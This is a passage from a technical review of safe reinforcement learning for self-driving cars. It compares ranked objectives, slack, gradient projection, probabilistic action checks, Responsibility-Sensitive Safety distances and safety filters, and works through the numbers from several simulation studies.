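They compared this with a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speed and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and increasing the weight on crashes didn't reliably reduce them. This is evidence that weights are hard to tune when learning from recorded data. But they tested only a few weights, with one learning algorithm in one driving environment, so another weight might still work.

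Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget, assuming that the recorded data cover the relevant situations well. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as much data. It also grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 40,000 at the value of 0.995 used in the experiments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose for deep networks. It is more useful for showing what the excess depends on than for predicting how many collisions a car will have.

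LexiSafe therefore removes the hand-tuned weight, but the designer still has to choose a budget for each cost, rank the costs, and decide how closely the agent should follow the recorded behaviour.

### Changing the direction of training

Other methods are designed to protect safety in each policy update. Policy-gradient methods calculate a gradient for each aim, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would improve that aim fastest. When the gradients for speed and safety conflict, the update has to be a compromise between them.

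A network with only two parameters is enough to show the options. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for speed and (−1, 1) for safety, so following the speed gradient makes the car less safe. The table gives the approximate effect of five different updates, all scaled to the same length:

| Update | Change in speed aim | Change in safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gradient alone | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum of both gradients | 0 | +1.00 |
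| Speed gradient without the part that harms safety | +0.71 | 0 |
| The same, with a margin of 2 degrees | +0.68 | +0.05 |
| Direction with the best result for the worse-off aim | +0.45 | +0.45 |

To address the problem in the maze, Tercan and Prabhu add a margin to the update. Their method improves the first aim until it reaches its threshold, then works on the next while protecting the first. Removing only the harmful part of a gradient would protect the first aim if updates were infinitely small. Real updates are larger, so an aim can get worse even when the slope in that direction is zero, just as a step from the top of a rounded hill leads slightly downhill. The margin compensates by turning each update slightly toward the protected aim.

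They tested the method on two mazes, with ten training runs on each. In one, the first aim was to avoid bad tiles, which each carried a penalty of 4 or 5, and the second was to finish quickly. The penalties arose along the way, as in the failure that Vamplew and co-authors found. Seven runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate. In the other maze, where reaching the goal came first, only four did.

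These results show that the method can solve both types of problem, but not that it does so reliably. Tercan and Prabhu built on a very simple policy-gradient method and expect more stable ones to do better. If a method for training a self-driving car failed in three runs out of ten, the designer would at least have to train several agents and test them all.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that Tercan and Prabhu's method still needs thresholds that suit the scale of each reward, which requires prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their own method uses no thresholds. Among the updates that don't make any higher-ranked aim worse, it looks for the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked aim, as in the third row of the table. A fast projection algorithm finds this update up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers.

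Sometimes every possible change would harm at least one aim, so training stops. To prevent this, the method randomly selects how many of the top-ranked aims to consider at each update. With three aims, it might work on safety alone in one update, on safety and traffic rules in the next, and on all three in another. If it finds no useful update for the selected aims, it drops the lowest-ranked one and tries again.

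Qiu and colleagues report that, in variants of a two-dimensional navigation task, their method performed better and was more stable than Tercan and Prabhu's method and one by Skalse and colleagues. They mention lane changing as a motivation, with collision avoidance ranked above lane keeping and speed, but they didn't test the method on driving. Tercan and Prabhu's experiments also give some reason for caution. In a task where an agent had to find the right leaf of a branching tree, updates failed without a margin and succeeded with a suitable one. The random selection of aims may overcome this problem, but results from a navigation task don't show whether it would in traffic.

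Without thresholds, the method also can't treat a small difference in safety as acceptable, so like any agent with a strict lexicographic order, it should learn to brake and wait at the left turn even in light traffic. Qiu and colleagues include an optional allowance for losses on higher-ranked aims, set to 0 by default, but it limits the loss per training update, not per drive. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and an allowance of 0.1, each update could lower the safety value by about 0.00003, so 10,000 updates could lower it by 0.3.

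Zhang and colleagues' harmonic policy iteration, developed for driving, uses the approach in the last row of the table. It searches near the sum of the speed and safety gradients for the update that most improves whichever aim would benefit less. They combined it with distributional soft actor-critic, which learns a distribution of future rewards instead of only their average.

The stated budget is 0, which would require every step to be free of safety costs. But the costs grow smoothly as the car gets closer to other vehicles or the edge of the road, and never reach 0. At 10 metres per second, the cost for following another car is about 1.2 at a distance of 5 metres and 0.003 at 20 metres, so no drive in traffic could meet the budget. The budget also doesn't affect the updates, because the weight on safety is fixed at 1 however far the cost exceeds the limit. In practice, the method balances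 speed against safety and has no level at which safety is good enough.

The agent drove in simulated multi-lane traffic with 600 to 1,200 vehicles per hour. During training, it reached its destination more often and collided less than an agent trained with the original method. Zhang and colleagues then tested it in 50 new scenarios totaling 600 km, and it had no collisions. They didn't compare it with an agent that used a multiplier to enforce the budget during training, so the results don't show whether the harmonic update works better.

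A test of 600 km is also short for measuring collision risk. If collisions occur independently, a car that averages one collision every 200 km would complete the test without any about 5% of the time. A car that averages one every 2,000 km, roughly Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenagers, would do so about 74% of the time.

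## Checking actions outside the learned safety value

Floors, slacks and budgets all depend on learned estimates of risk, which may be wrong. Some designers therefore use a separate check to enforce the limit. The agent still learns to drive quickly and comfortably, but it can take only actions that pass the check. The check can also be wrong, because it relies on assumptions about traffic, brakes and sensors.

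### A probability computed from a traffic model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) calculate the risk of each action before the agent starts learning. The designer writes a requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and sets a minimum probability of meeting it. For example, the probability that the car never collides might have to be above 0.99.

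The calculation uses value iteration, as Wray and colleagues' route planner did, so it needs a model of how likely each next state is. If the requirement is to reach the goal without a collision, the update is

P(s, a) ← the average of max P(s′, a′)

The average is over the possible next states s′, and P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. Once the values converge, P(s, a) is the probability of reaching the goal without a collision if the car takes action a now and drives as safely as possible afterward. The agent may take any action with a P above the threshold. If there is none, it takes the action with the highest P. This rule works like a fixed floor, except that its numbers come from a different source and are not distorted by discounting.

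Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian. They set the threshold at 0.9999. The agent could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate, and a deep Q-network learned which of the passing actions was quickest. These are the results of 10,000 simulated runs:

| | Collisions, other car only | Time steps | Collisions, car and pedestrian | Time steps |
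|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among passing actions | 0% | 76.3 | 0% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 2.18% | 26.6 | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Deep Q-network with a collision penalty | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Deep Q-network with the check | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 28.5 |

In the first row, even an agent that chose actions at random never collided, which shows that the safety came from the check. The check made the turn 52% slower with only the other car and 28% slower with both road users, but faster with only the pedestrian. A larger collision penalty could not replace the check, because at a penalty of 5, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the car never left its starting position.

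A run of 10,000 turns without a collision doesn't confirm that the car meets the threshold. A car with a collision risk of exactly 0.0001 per turn would complete that many turns without a collision about 37% of the time. Bouton and colleagues also claim that the trained policy inherits the guarantee, but small risks can add up, as with a floor. An agent that took a new risk of almost 0.0001 at each of 28 steps would have a total risk of nearly 0.28% per turn. That would mean about 28 collisions in 10,000 turns, so their agent, which had none, did much better.

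Value iteration also needs a finite number of states, so they divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 metres per second (1 metre per second for the pedestrian). This gives 204 states for the agent's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To avoid calculating them all, they solved the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian and allowed only actions that passed both checks. If no action passed both, the agent braked hard.

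A car's position usually falls between grid points, so the method takes a weighted average of the values at surrounding points. Bouton and colleagues suggest making the threshold stricter to cover the resulting error, but they don't measure the error. The threshold is already 0.9999, so if the average could overstate P by 0.0001, the threshold would have to rise to 1, and no action could exceed it.

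The method still uses a threshold, but the uncertainty is now in the traffic model. Bouton and colleagues say that this model must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads, and they assume that the agent knows which way every other car will turn. The simulated traffic appears to have followed the same model as the calculation, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar condition for a method by Fulton and Platzer, which is provably safe if its model is correct, or if at least one of several models is correct at all times.

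A grid for 32 vehicles would be far too large to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) instead uses short-term predictions to remove unsafe actions, and assumes that each vehicle carries out only one manoeuvre within the prediction period. This takes much less computation, but the assumption fails if a driver changes his mind halfway through a manoeuvre.

### A safe following distance

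A check can also limit a physical quantity, such as distance, without using probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such limits, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They had argued a year earlier that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the premise that no car can make itself absolutely safe. A car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it, and could rule this out only by staying in the parking lot. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, whereas a safety value counts every collision, whoever is to blame. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility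 is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule gives a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or 0 if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at rate a during the response time and then brakes at rate b, while the car in front brakes at rate B from the start.

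*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates this distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the car behind brakes at 0.6 g and the car in front at 0.7 g, the car behind covers 12.9 metres before it starts braking and another 59.5 metres before it stops. The car in front stops in 45.5 metres, so the minimum distance is 26.9 metres.

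The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

| | Front car brakes at 0.7 g | Front car brakes at 1.0 g | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind brakes at 0.6 g | 26.9 m | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| Car behind brakes at 0.3 g | 86.4 m | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |

If the distance falls below the minimum, the car must start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, if the car in front never brakes harder than assumed or drives backward. All distances above the minimum count as safe, so a learning agent can choose freely among them, as it can among actions above a floor.

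The formula contains no probabilities, but choosing a braking rate for it means choosing a level of risk. A car that assumes the car in front will brake at no more than 0.7 g, and so follows at 26.9 metres, can be 13.6 metres too close if that car brakes at 1.0 g. Whether 0.7 g is adequate depends on how often drivers brake harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a higher rate makes the guarantee hold more often but makes the car extremely defensive, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends adjusting the values to what people expect where the car operates.

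Koopman and colleagues doubt that any single set of rates will suit all conditions. Better tyres or brakes can make the car in front stop faster than expected, and worn or wet brakes can make the car behind stop more slowly. If the car in front is on a good surface and the car behind is on ice, where it might brake at only 0.05 g, the minimum distance is about 700 metres, which would be unacceptable on a dry summer road.

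Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing road conditions into narrow ranges, such as flat dry pavement or a hill with patches of ice, each with its own minimum distance. The car would use the weather, maps and its own measurements to judge which range applies. The proof then holds within each range, and the remaining risk is that the car has picked the wrong one. This makes the probability explicit again, but they leave the mathematics of switching between ranges to future work.

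Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only the positions where the two cars stop. A rear car with much better brakes than the front car could hit it while both are still braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car brakes harder. They add a second formula for it.

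Every version of the check needs correct measurements of distance and speed. RSS applies its probability threshold to the sensors that provide them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours of driving and require at least two independent systems to detect each object. They say designers can validate this target with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog or glare could affect both at once.

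*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) accounts for measurement error in its safety check. At an intersection with a blocked view, the check assumes that a hidden car is approaching at maximum speed from the nearest point the agent can't see. For visible cars, it allows for errors of up to three standard deviations in distance and speed, and treats larger errors as impossible. If the errors were normally distributed, about one measurement in 740 would exceed that limit in the dangerous direction.

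### When a worst-case check keeps the car from merging

A car that merges between two others needs a safe distance to both. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers a worst case in which the car ahead brakes to a stop while the car behind accelerates, and the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react. With this reaction time, speeds of 25 metres per second and the rates from the first example, the RSS formula gives a distance of 115 metres to the car behind. Adding 26.9 metres in front and 5 metres for the car itself brings the required gap to about 147 metres. The car would never merge between drivers who follow at two seconds, because they leave only 50 metres.

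If the driver behind holds a steady speed before reacting, the required distance behind falls to 70 metres and the required gap to 102 metres, which is still twice the gap available in the traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say a car that changes lanes only when nobody else has to adjust would block traffic, and that most societies would consider this overcautious.

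The measured effect of a check on merging varies a lot. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes three learned policies for joining a platoon, a line of cars that drive close together. The check blocked lane changes when the time to a collision with the car ahead or behind was too short. Across four levels of traffic, the collision rate fell to between 0% and 0.1%, and the car still joined the platoon in 91.6% to 97.1% of attempts. The car abandoned the attempts that would have ended in a collision, which is a modest drawback. But this check is based on the current time to collision, rather than on the worst possible behavior by everyone on the road.

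In *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019), the car merged more often with less defensive settings, but it also had to use its emergency manoeuvre more often. None of the simulated runs ended in a collision.

*CARGO* (2026) reports a much lower success rate. In dense traffic, its agents merged in only 31% of runs, compared with 18.67% for the best earlier method. Many of the other runs ended with neither a collision nor a merge, so counting only collisions would make these agents look better than they are. The low rate isn't necessarily due to excessive caution, because dense traffic leaves few gaps for any driver.

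The timing of the check also matters. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests a safety layer that guards against errors in detecting obstacles. In one simulator, the layer could warn the planner early enough for it to change course, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. In another, the planner responded too late or not at all, and every run ended early. The layer also braked hard less often when it could use lane information from the learned system, because it could ignore falsely detected obstacles outside the car's lane. Using that information, however, makes the check depend partly on the system it is supposed to guard against.

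The consequences also depend on what the car does when no action passes the check. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check by Krasowski and co-authors that blocks a lane change if any surrounding vehicle could reach the same space. If it blocks every option, the car follows the vehicle in front using adaptive cruise control. This is harmless on an open highway but not on a ramp that is about to end.

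Several researchers have tried to make the rules less strict. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lets the car swerve as well as brake, which reduces the distance it needs, and suggests taking turn signals into account. *A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2024) adds rules for merging when other drivers cooperate. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the creators of RSS, replaces the assumption of hard braking with any specified pattern of braking, provided that both cars can stop without colliding. The shorter distances depend on room to swerve, truthful signals, and drivers who cooperate or brake as expected.

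### Planners and filters around the learned policy

A planner can also improve on the learned policy's suggestion. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a conference in 2023, applies this approach to highway driving. Model predictive control plans a path for the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. To save time, the planner usually searches only near its previous plan. If that plan was to stay behind a slow truck, the planner may never evaluate overtaking.

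In SRMPC, a learned policy proposes a new path at each step, and the planner looks for the best path near it. The planner doesn't have to follow the proposal, but it needs a reasonable starting point. The policy learns with a state-dependent multiplier on a hand-designed measure of danger, which is based on the distance to other cars and the speed relative to them.

Fischer and colleagues compared the combination with each of its parts in 1,000 simulated drives on a three-lane highway. The table shows how many drives ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road:

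| | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Planner alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| SRMPC | 21.5% | 35.3% |

SRMPC was safer than either part and kept close to the target speed of 25 metres per second, but it still failed in more than a fifth of drives in light traffic. One reason may be that the planner can break its collision constraints by accepting a penalty. This ensures that it always finds a path, but it turns the limit back into a penalty weight. The planner also relies on a simplified model of the car and on an approximation that is accurate only near the proposed path. Fischer and colleagues suggest basing the measure of danger on RSS in future.

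A safety filter changes the policy's action only as much as the limit requires. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with a cautious learned policy in a method called RUDC. The policy maximizes the average of the worst 25% of outcomes, as estimated by five networks.

The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the square of the required distance. In the basic version, h may shrink by at most a set fraction at each step. Suppose the required distance is 10 metres, the fraction is 10%, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. At a distance of 20 metres, h is 300 and may fall to 270, so the gap can close by 0.76 metres in that step. At 12 metres, it can close by less than 0.2 metres. The car therefore has to slow its approach as it gets nearer, and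 h never falls below 0.

Li and colleagues object that a fixed filter corrects confident and uncertain decisions alike. Their filter becomes looser when the five networks agree and the spread of bad outcomes is small, and stricter when uncertainty is unusually high. They tested it at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. These are the results for left turns in dense traffic, using one of their two types of barrier:

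| | Reached the goal | Froze | Collision or traffic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Best earlier method | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| RUDC without the filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| RUDC | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

One of the earlier methods, which used a Lagrange multiplier, reached the goal in 67.8% of runs. The fixed filter froze the car in 82% to 88% of runs across both types of barrier and both driving tasks, which is the strongest evidence here that a strict check can stop a car altogether. The fixed filter's low violation rate is misleading, because 29% of the runs in which the car didn't freeze ended in a violation, compared with 8% for RUDC.

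But part of the freezing may come from training. Li and colleagues explain that a car that hardly moves can't collect the varied experience it needs to improve. They also chose the filter settings that gave the fewest violations, which favours a car that stands still. Bouton and colleagues' agent also trained under its check, yet it completed the turn without much delay, so an outside check doesn't have to freeze the car.

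RUDC's check isn't fully independent of what the agent has learned. If all five networks underestimate the same danger, their estimates may agree, and the filter will loosen when it most needs to be strict. The filter also depends on another learned network to correct errors in its predictions, which otherwise assume that other vehicles keep a constant velocity.

Loosening the filter also weakens the guarantee. If the filter allows h to fall by an extra amount δ at each step, then with a rate of 10% per step, h can drop below 0 and eventually reach −10δ. The filter loosens whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens twice as steeply above the 97.5th. Li and colleagues therefore still have to choose thresholds, but theirs apply to the networks' uncertainty, and neither percentile corresponds to a particular risk of collision.

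## What driving experiments show about thresholds

The left-turn example shows how a threshold works, but its numbers are invented. Several research groups have trained simulated cars with thresholds and compared them with cars that learn from a single reward. These experiments can help show whether thresholds reduce collisions and how much depends on the number the designer chooses. In most of them, the agents also differ in other ways, so any improvement may not be due to the threshold alone.

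### Ranked aims against a single reward

Li and Czarnecki tested their agents in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at an intersection where cars on a minor road must yield to those on a major one. Each episode gave the agent a random route through random traffic, and ended in a collision or when time ran out. These are the results over 1,000 episodes:

| | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for the turn |
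|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked aims with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked aims with slack and per-vehicle safety values | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The collision rate fell by two-thirds between the first row and the second. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of each rate is at most 1.5 percentage points, so random variation between test episodes can't explain the difference. Li and Czarnecki don't report repeated training runs, however, so random variation in training might explain it.

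The ranked agent also had less to learn, because it had hand-written rules for its first and last aims and the weighted agent had none. It explored one aim at a time, so it could practise yielding without first crashing on the way to the intersection. Gábor and colleagues attributed their method's advantage in tic-tac-toe to exploration, which may also explain the ranked agent's advantage here. A weighted agent with the same rules and a similar way of exploring would have been a better comparison.

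Li and Czarnecki tried other weights, but the results were not significantly better. They acknowledge that good weights may exist, but each new set requires training the agent again, and the weighted agent had already trained for 30 hours. For part of its training, that agent seemed to collide less, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear.

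Both agents used slack, so the threshold does not explain the improvement from 10.9% to 3.6%. The better agent estimated a separate safety value for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles and used the lowest, so it could learn about many vehicles from one scene. It learned a good policy within 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the other ranked agent, although each of its steps took almost twice as long to compute.

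Taking the lowest value understates the risk when several vehicles are dangerous. If two cars each pose an independent 0.04 risk of collision when the agent goes, the total risk is about 0.078, but the lowest value is only −0.04. If braking has a value of −0.01 and the slack is 0.05, the agent would accept going because the loss of safety appears to be 0.03, although it is really about 0.068. In the experiments, the agent still had far fewer collisions, which suggests that better estimates can matter as much as the rule that uses them. Li and Czarnecki didn't give the weighted agent per-vehicle values, so their results don't show how much those values would have helped it.

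They also tested the best agent on a ring road it had never seen, where it collided in 3.5% of episodes. None of their agents used a fixed floor, so the experiment doesn't test their case for preferring slack to a fixed floor, which rests on their arguments about learning errors.

Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to streets with up to 30 pedestrians near the car. The agent could accelerate, slow down gently, brake hard or hold its speed, and it ranked safety above speed. A second agent learned from the sum of the safety and speed rewards. Deshpande and colleagues trained each type with and without a network layer that remembers recent observations, then ran each agent for 100 episodes in the CARLA environment it had trained in:

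| | Summed reward | Ranked aims | Summed reward, with memory | Ranked aims, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Reached the goal in time | 95% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Average speed (metres per second) | 3.46 | 5.60 | 5.07 | 6.01 |
| Stops per episode | 11.5 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The collision results are too close to tell the agents apart. An agent with a 2% chance of colliding in each episode would still complete 100 episodes without a collision about 13% of the time. The difference in driving style is more convincing. The ranked agents drove faster, stopped less and kept further from pedestrians. In towns they hadn't seen before, the ranked agents again had no collisions, while the agents with a summed reward collided in 4% and 2% of episodes.

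But the summed reward is a weak baseline. It gives −4 for a collision and −1 for every 0.1-second step at which the car stands still. Leaving aside the reward for near misses, the car is penalized more for waiting half a second for a pedestrian than for hitting one. Deshpande and colleagues report no search for a better weight, so their results show that ranked aims can beat this sum, but they provide little evidence about weighted rewards in general.

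*RefineDrive* (2026) compares agents with fewer differences, because both start from the same trained network. One then learns from a combined driving score and the other from a layered reward that puts safety first. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic scenes, both made the same average progress. The layered reward raised the score for staying on the drivable area to 98.2 out of 100 but did not change the collision score from its level before this stage of training. These gains are small, perhaps because the layered reward has less of an advantage when the agents are otherwise alike, or because the network was already close to the maximum score.

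### Slack as a percentage of the best value

Deshpande and colleagues changed how slack works. Li and Czarnecki subtract a fixed amount from the best action's safety value, whereas Deshpande and colleagues multiply that value by a percentage:

Q(s, a) ≥ percentage × max Q(s, a′)

If the threshold is 90% of the best action's value and that value is 10, every action worth at least 9 is admissible. This works for positive values but not for the negative ones that a collision penalty produces. In heavy traffic at the left turn, braking is the safest action, with a value of −0.08. The threshold is then −0.072, which is higher than −0.08, so no action meets it. The algorithm always admits the best action, so the agent brakes. With any percentage below 100, the agent behaves like one with a strict ranking and never turns.

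Percentages above 100 do allow some loss of safety, but they allow the most when the situation is already dangerous:

| Percentage | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 187.5% | Brake | Brake |
| 187.5% to just under 200% | Brake | Creep |
| 200% to just under 400% | Creep | Creep |
| 400% to just under 750% | Go | Creep |
| 750% or more | Go | Go |

No percentage makes the car go in light traffic and brake in heavy traffic. At 190%, it does almost the opposite, waiting when the road is fairly safe and creeping forward when it isn't.

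The designer can fix this by adding 1 to every safety value. A value of −0.04 then becomes 0.96, which is the chance of avoiding a collision if any collision would be immediate. A percentage of 95% now gives a threshold of about 0.94 in light traffic, which all three actions meet, and about 0.87 in heavy traffic, which only braking meets. Any percentage between about 92.4% and 97% works. Adding 1 to every value would make no difference with ordinary slack, but a designer who uses a percentage has to decide what a value of zero means before choosing the percentage.

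How this affected the trained agents is unclear. Deshpande and colleagues don't state the percentage they used. Their formula for near misses, as printed, gives a positive number, so the safety values may often have been positive. If the values had been negative and the percentage below 100, the speed aim would have had almost no influence. The ranked agents averaged 5.6 to 6 metres per second with a limit of 8, which suggests that the speed aim had some influence.

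However, the printed formulas can't be quite what the agents learned from. The near-miss reward grows as a pedestrian gets further away, up to the edge of the danger zone. Adding the missing minus sign would turn the reward into a penalty, but the penalty would be smallest for the closest pedestrian. The speed reward is also highest for a car that barely moves. These are probably misprints, but they make the experiment hard to repeat.

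### Comparing distributions of returns

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of tolerance in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives*. They trained a network to estimate a distribution of returns for each action. They ranked safety first, followed by the risk of near misses, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

The network describes each distribution by its quantiles. If an action's 10% quantile is −1, then one time in ten the return is −1 or worse. To compare actions on one aim, the agent goes through these steps:

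1. Rescale the estimates for that aim, so that they are in units of their own standard deviation.
2. Build an ideal profile from the best value that any action has at each quantile.
3. Score each action by its average distance from the ideal, with smaller distances better.
4. Treat two actions as equally good if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance, ε.

The agent removes an action if another one beats it by more than ε, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective. The tolerance ε therefore plays the same role as slack.

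Abouelazm and colleagues' formulas don't support their argument that this comparison keeps information a single statistic would lose. In the left turn in light traffic, if any collision is immediate, going has a return of −1 in the worst 4% of cases and 0 in the rest, while braking has a return of −1 in only the worst 1%. Braking is the best action at every quantile, so it is the ideal. Going differs from it by 1 over 3% of the range, so the average distance is 0.03. The difference between their average returns, −0.04 and −0.01, is also 0.03.

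The same is true of any set of actions. The ideal is never below an action at any quantile, so an action's average distance from it is the ideal's average minus the action's average. When the agent subtracts one action's score from another's, the ideal cancels out, leaving the difference between the two actions' averages. As long as the rescaling is the same for every action, the method is ordinary slack measured in standard deviations.

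Measuring the tolerance in standard deviations can make it grow with the danger, as a percentage does. If the agent computes the standard deviation from all the estimates in the current state, it is about 0.15 at the left turn in light traffic and 0.45 in heavy traffic. A tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations then allows a loss of 0.03 in light traffic, just enough for the car to go, and 0.089 in heavy traffic, enough for it to creep. If the agent instead used a standard deviation taken over many states, the permitted loss would be the same in every state.

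The tests took place in CARLA at three intersections without traffic lights, none of which the agents had seen in training. The agents drove using a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each one three times from different random starting points and tested each result three times. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. Traffic density is the number of active vehicles as a fraction of the maximum:

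| | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Weighted reward, five estimates combined | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Ranked aims, ε = 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Ranked aims, ε = 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |

The ranked agent had the fewest collisions at every traffic density when the tolerance was 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.4, it did little better than the weighted agents, and in the densest traffic it did slightly worse than the one that combined five estimates.

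Results for the weighted agents varied a lot. At a density of 0.75, the standard deviation was 15 percentage points for the agent with a single estimate and 3 for the ranked agent with ε = 0.2. If most of this variation comes from training, the difference between these two agents has a standard error of about 9 points. The 7-point advantage at ε = 0.4 could then easily be chance. The 16-point advantage at ε = 0.2 probably isn't, but three training runs are too few to be sure. The ranked agent's steadier results are also an advantage, since a designer may have time to train an agent only once.

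Abouelazm and colleagues controlled for confounds more carefully than the earlier studies did. The agent with five combined estimates shows that a larger network alone isn't enough. Another agent learned the five aims separately, as the ranked agent did, but chose actions by the average of the five values. It collided in 61.7% of runs at a density of 0.75, more than any other agent in the table. But a plain average gives comfort the same weight as safety, so this agent was bound to do badly. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test separate estimates with sensible weights. They took the weights for the other two agents from their own earlier work and tried no alternatives.

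Both ranked agents in the table also used the ranking during training, as Li and Czarnecki's agent did. Others applied it only when they chose an action, and with ε = 0.2 they had fewer collisions:

| At ε = 0.2 and density 0.75 | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking used in training | 31.4% | 0.5% | 67.9% |
| Ranking used only to choose actions | 27.7% | 3.2% | 64.6% |

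Abouelazm and colleagues call the agent in the first row their best because it reached the goal more often, but it also collided more often at all three densities. Most of its extra successes replaced runs in which the other agent neither crashed nor reached the goal. This is an odd choice for a method that puts safety first, although the differences are small enough that the order might change with more training runs.

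### When the agent looks only at bad outcomes

Abouelazm and colleagues also compared actions by conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. This gave the worst results of all, although it seems well suited to safety. At ε = 0.4, the agent collided in 44.8%, 69.2% and 73.8% of runs at the three densities. With another version, which combined the average return with its variance, the agent collided in 33.3%, 57% and 61.6%.

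Their explanation is that a single statistic discards the shape of the distribution. That can't be the whole story if their own comparison also reduces to a single statistic. The size of the tail may be part of the problem. Suppose the agent averages the worst 5% of outcomes at the left turn:

| | Brake | Creep | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Heavy traffic | −1 | −1 | −1 |

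In heavy traffic, every action has a collision risk above 5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all collisions. The three actions therefore tie on safety, and an agent that ranked only safety and speed would go. In light traffic, using the worst 5% exaggerates the differences between the actions, and the agent would brake if the slack were below 0.2. Using the worst 25% instead gives safety values of −0.32, −0.60 and −1 in heavy traffic, so the actions no longer tie.

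This is only a possible explanation, because the agents in the experiment also ranked near misses, and the returns in CARLA are more complicated than a single collision. Estimates of rare outcomes also tend to be noisier than averages. Concentrating on bad outcomes doesn't always fail, since the RUDC agent does this and did well at a simulated intersection. Abouelazm and colleagues made this comparison only at ε = 0.4, where their main method also had little advantage over a weighted reward.

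### Changing the number

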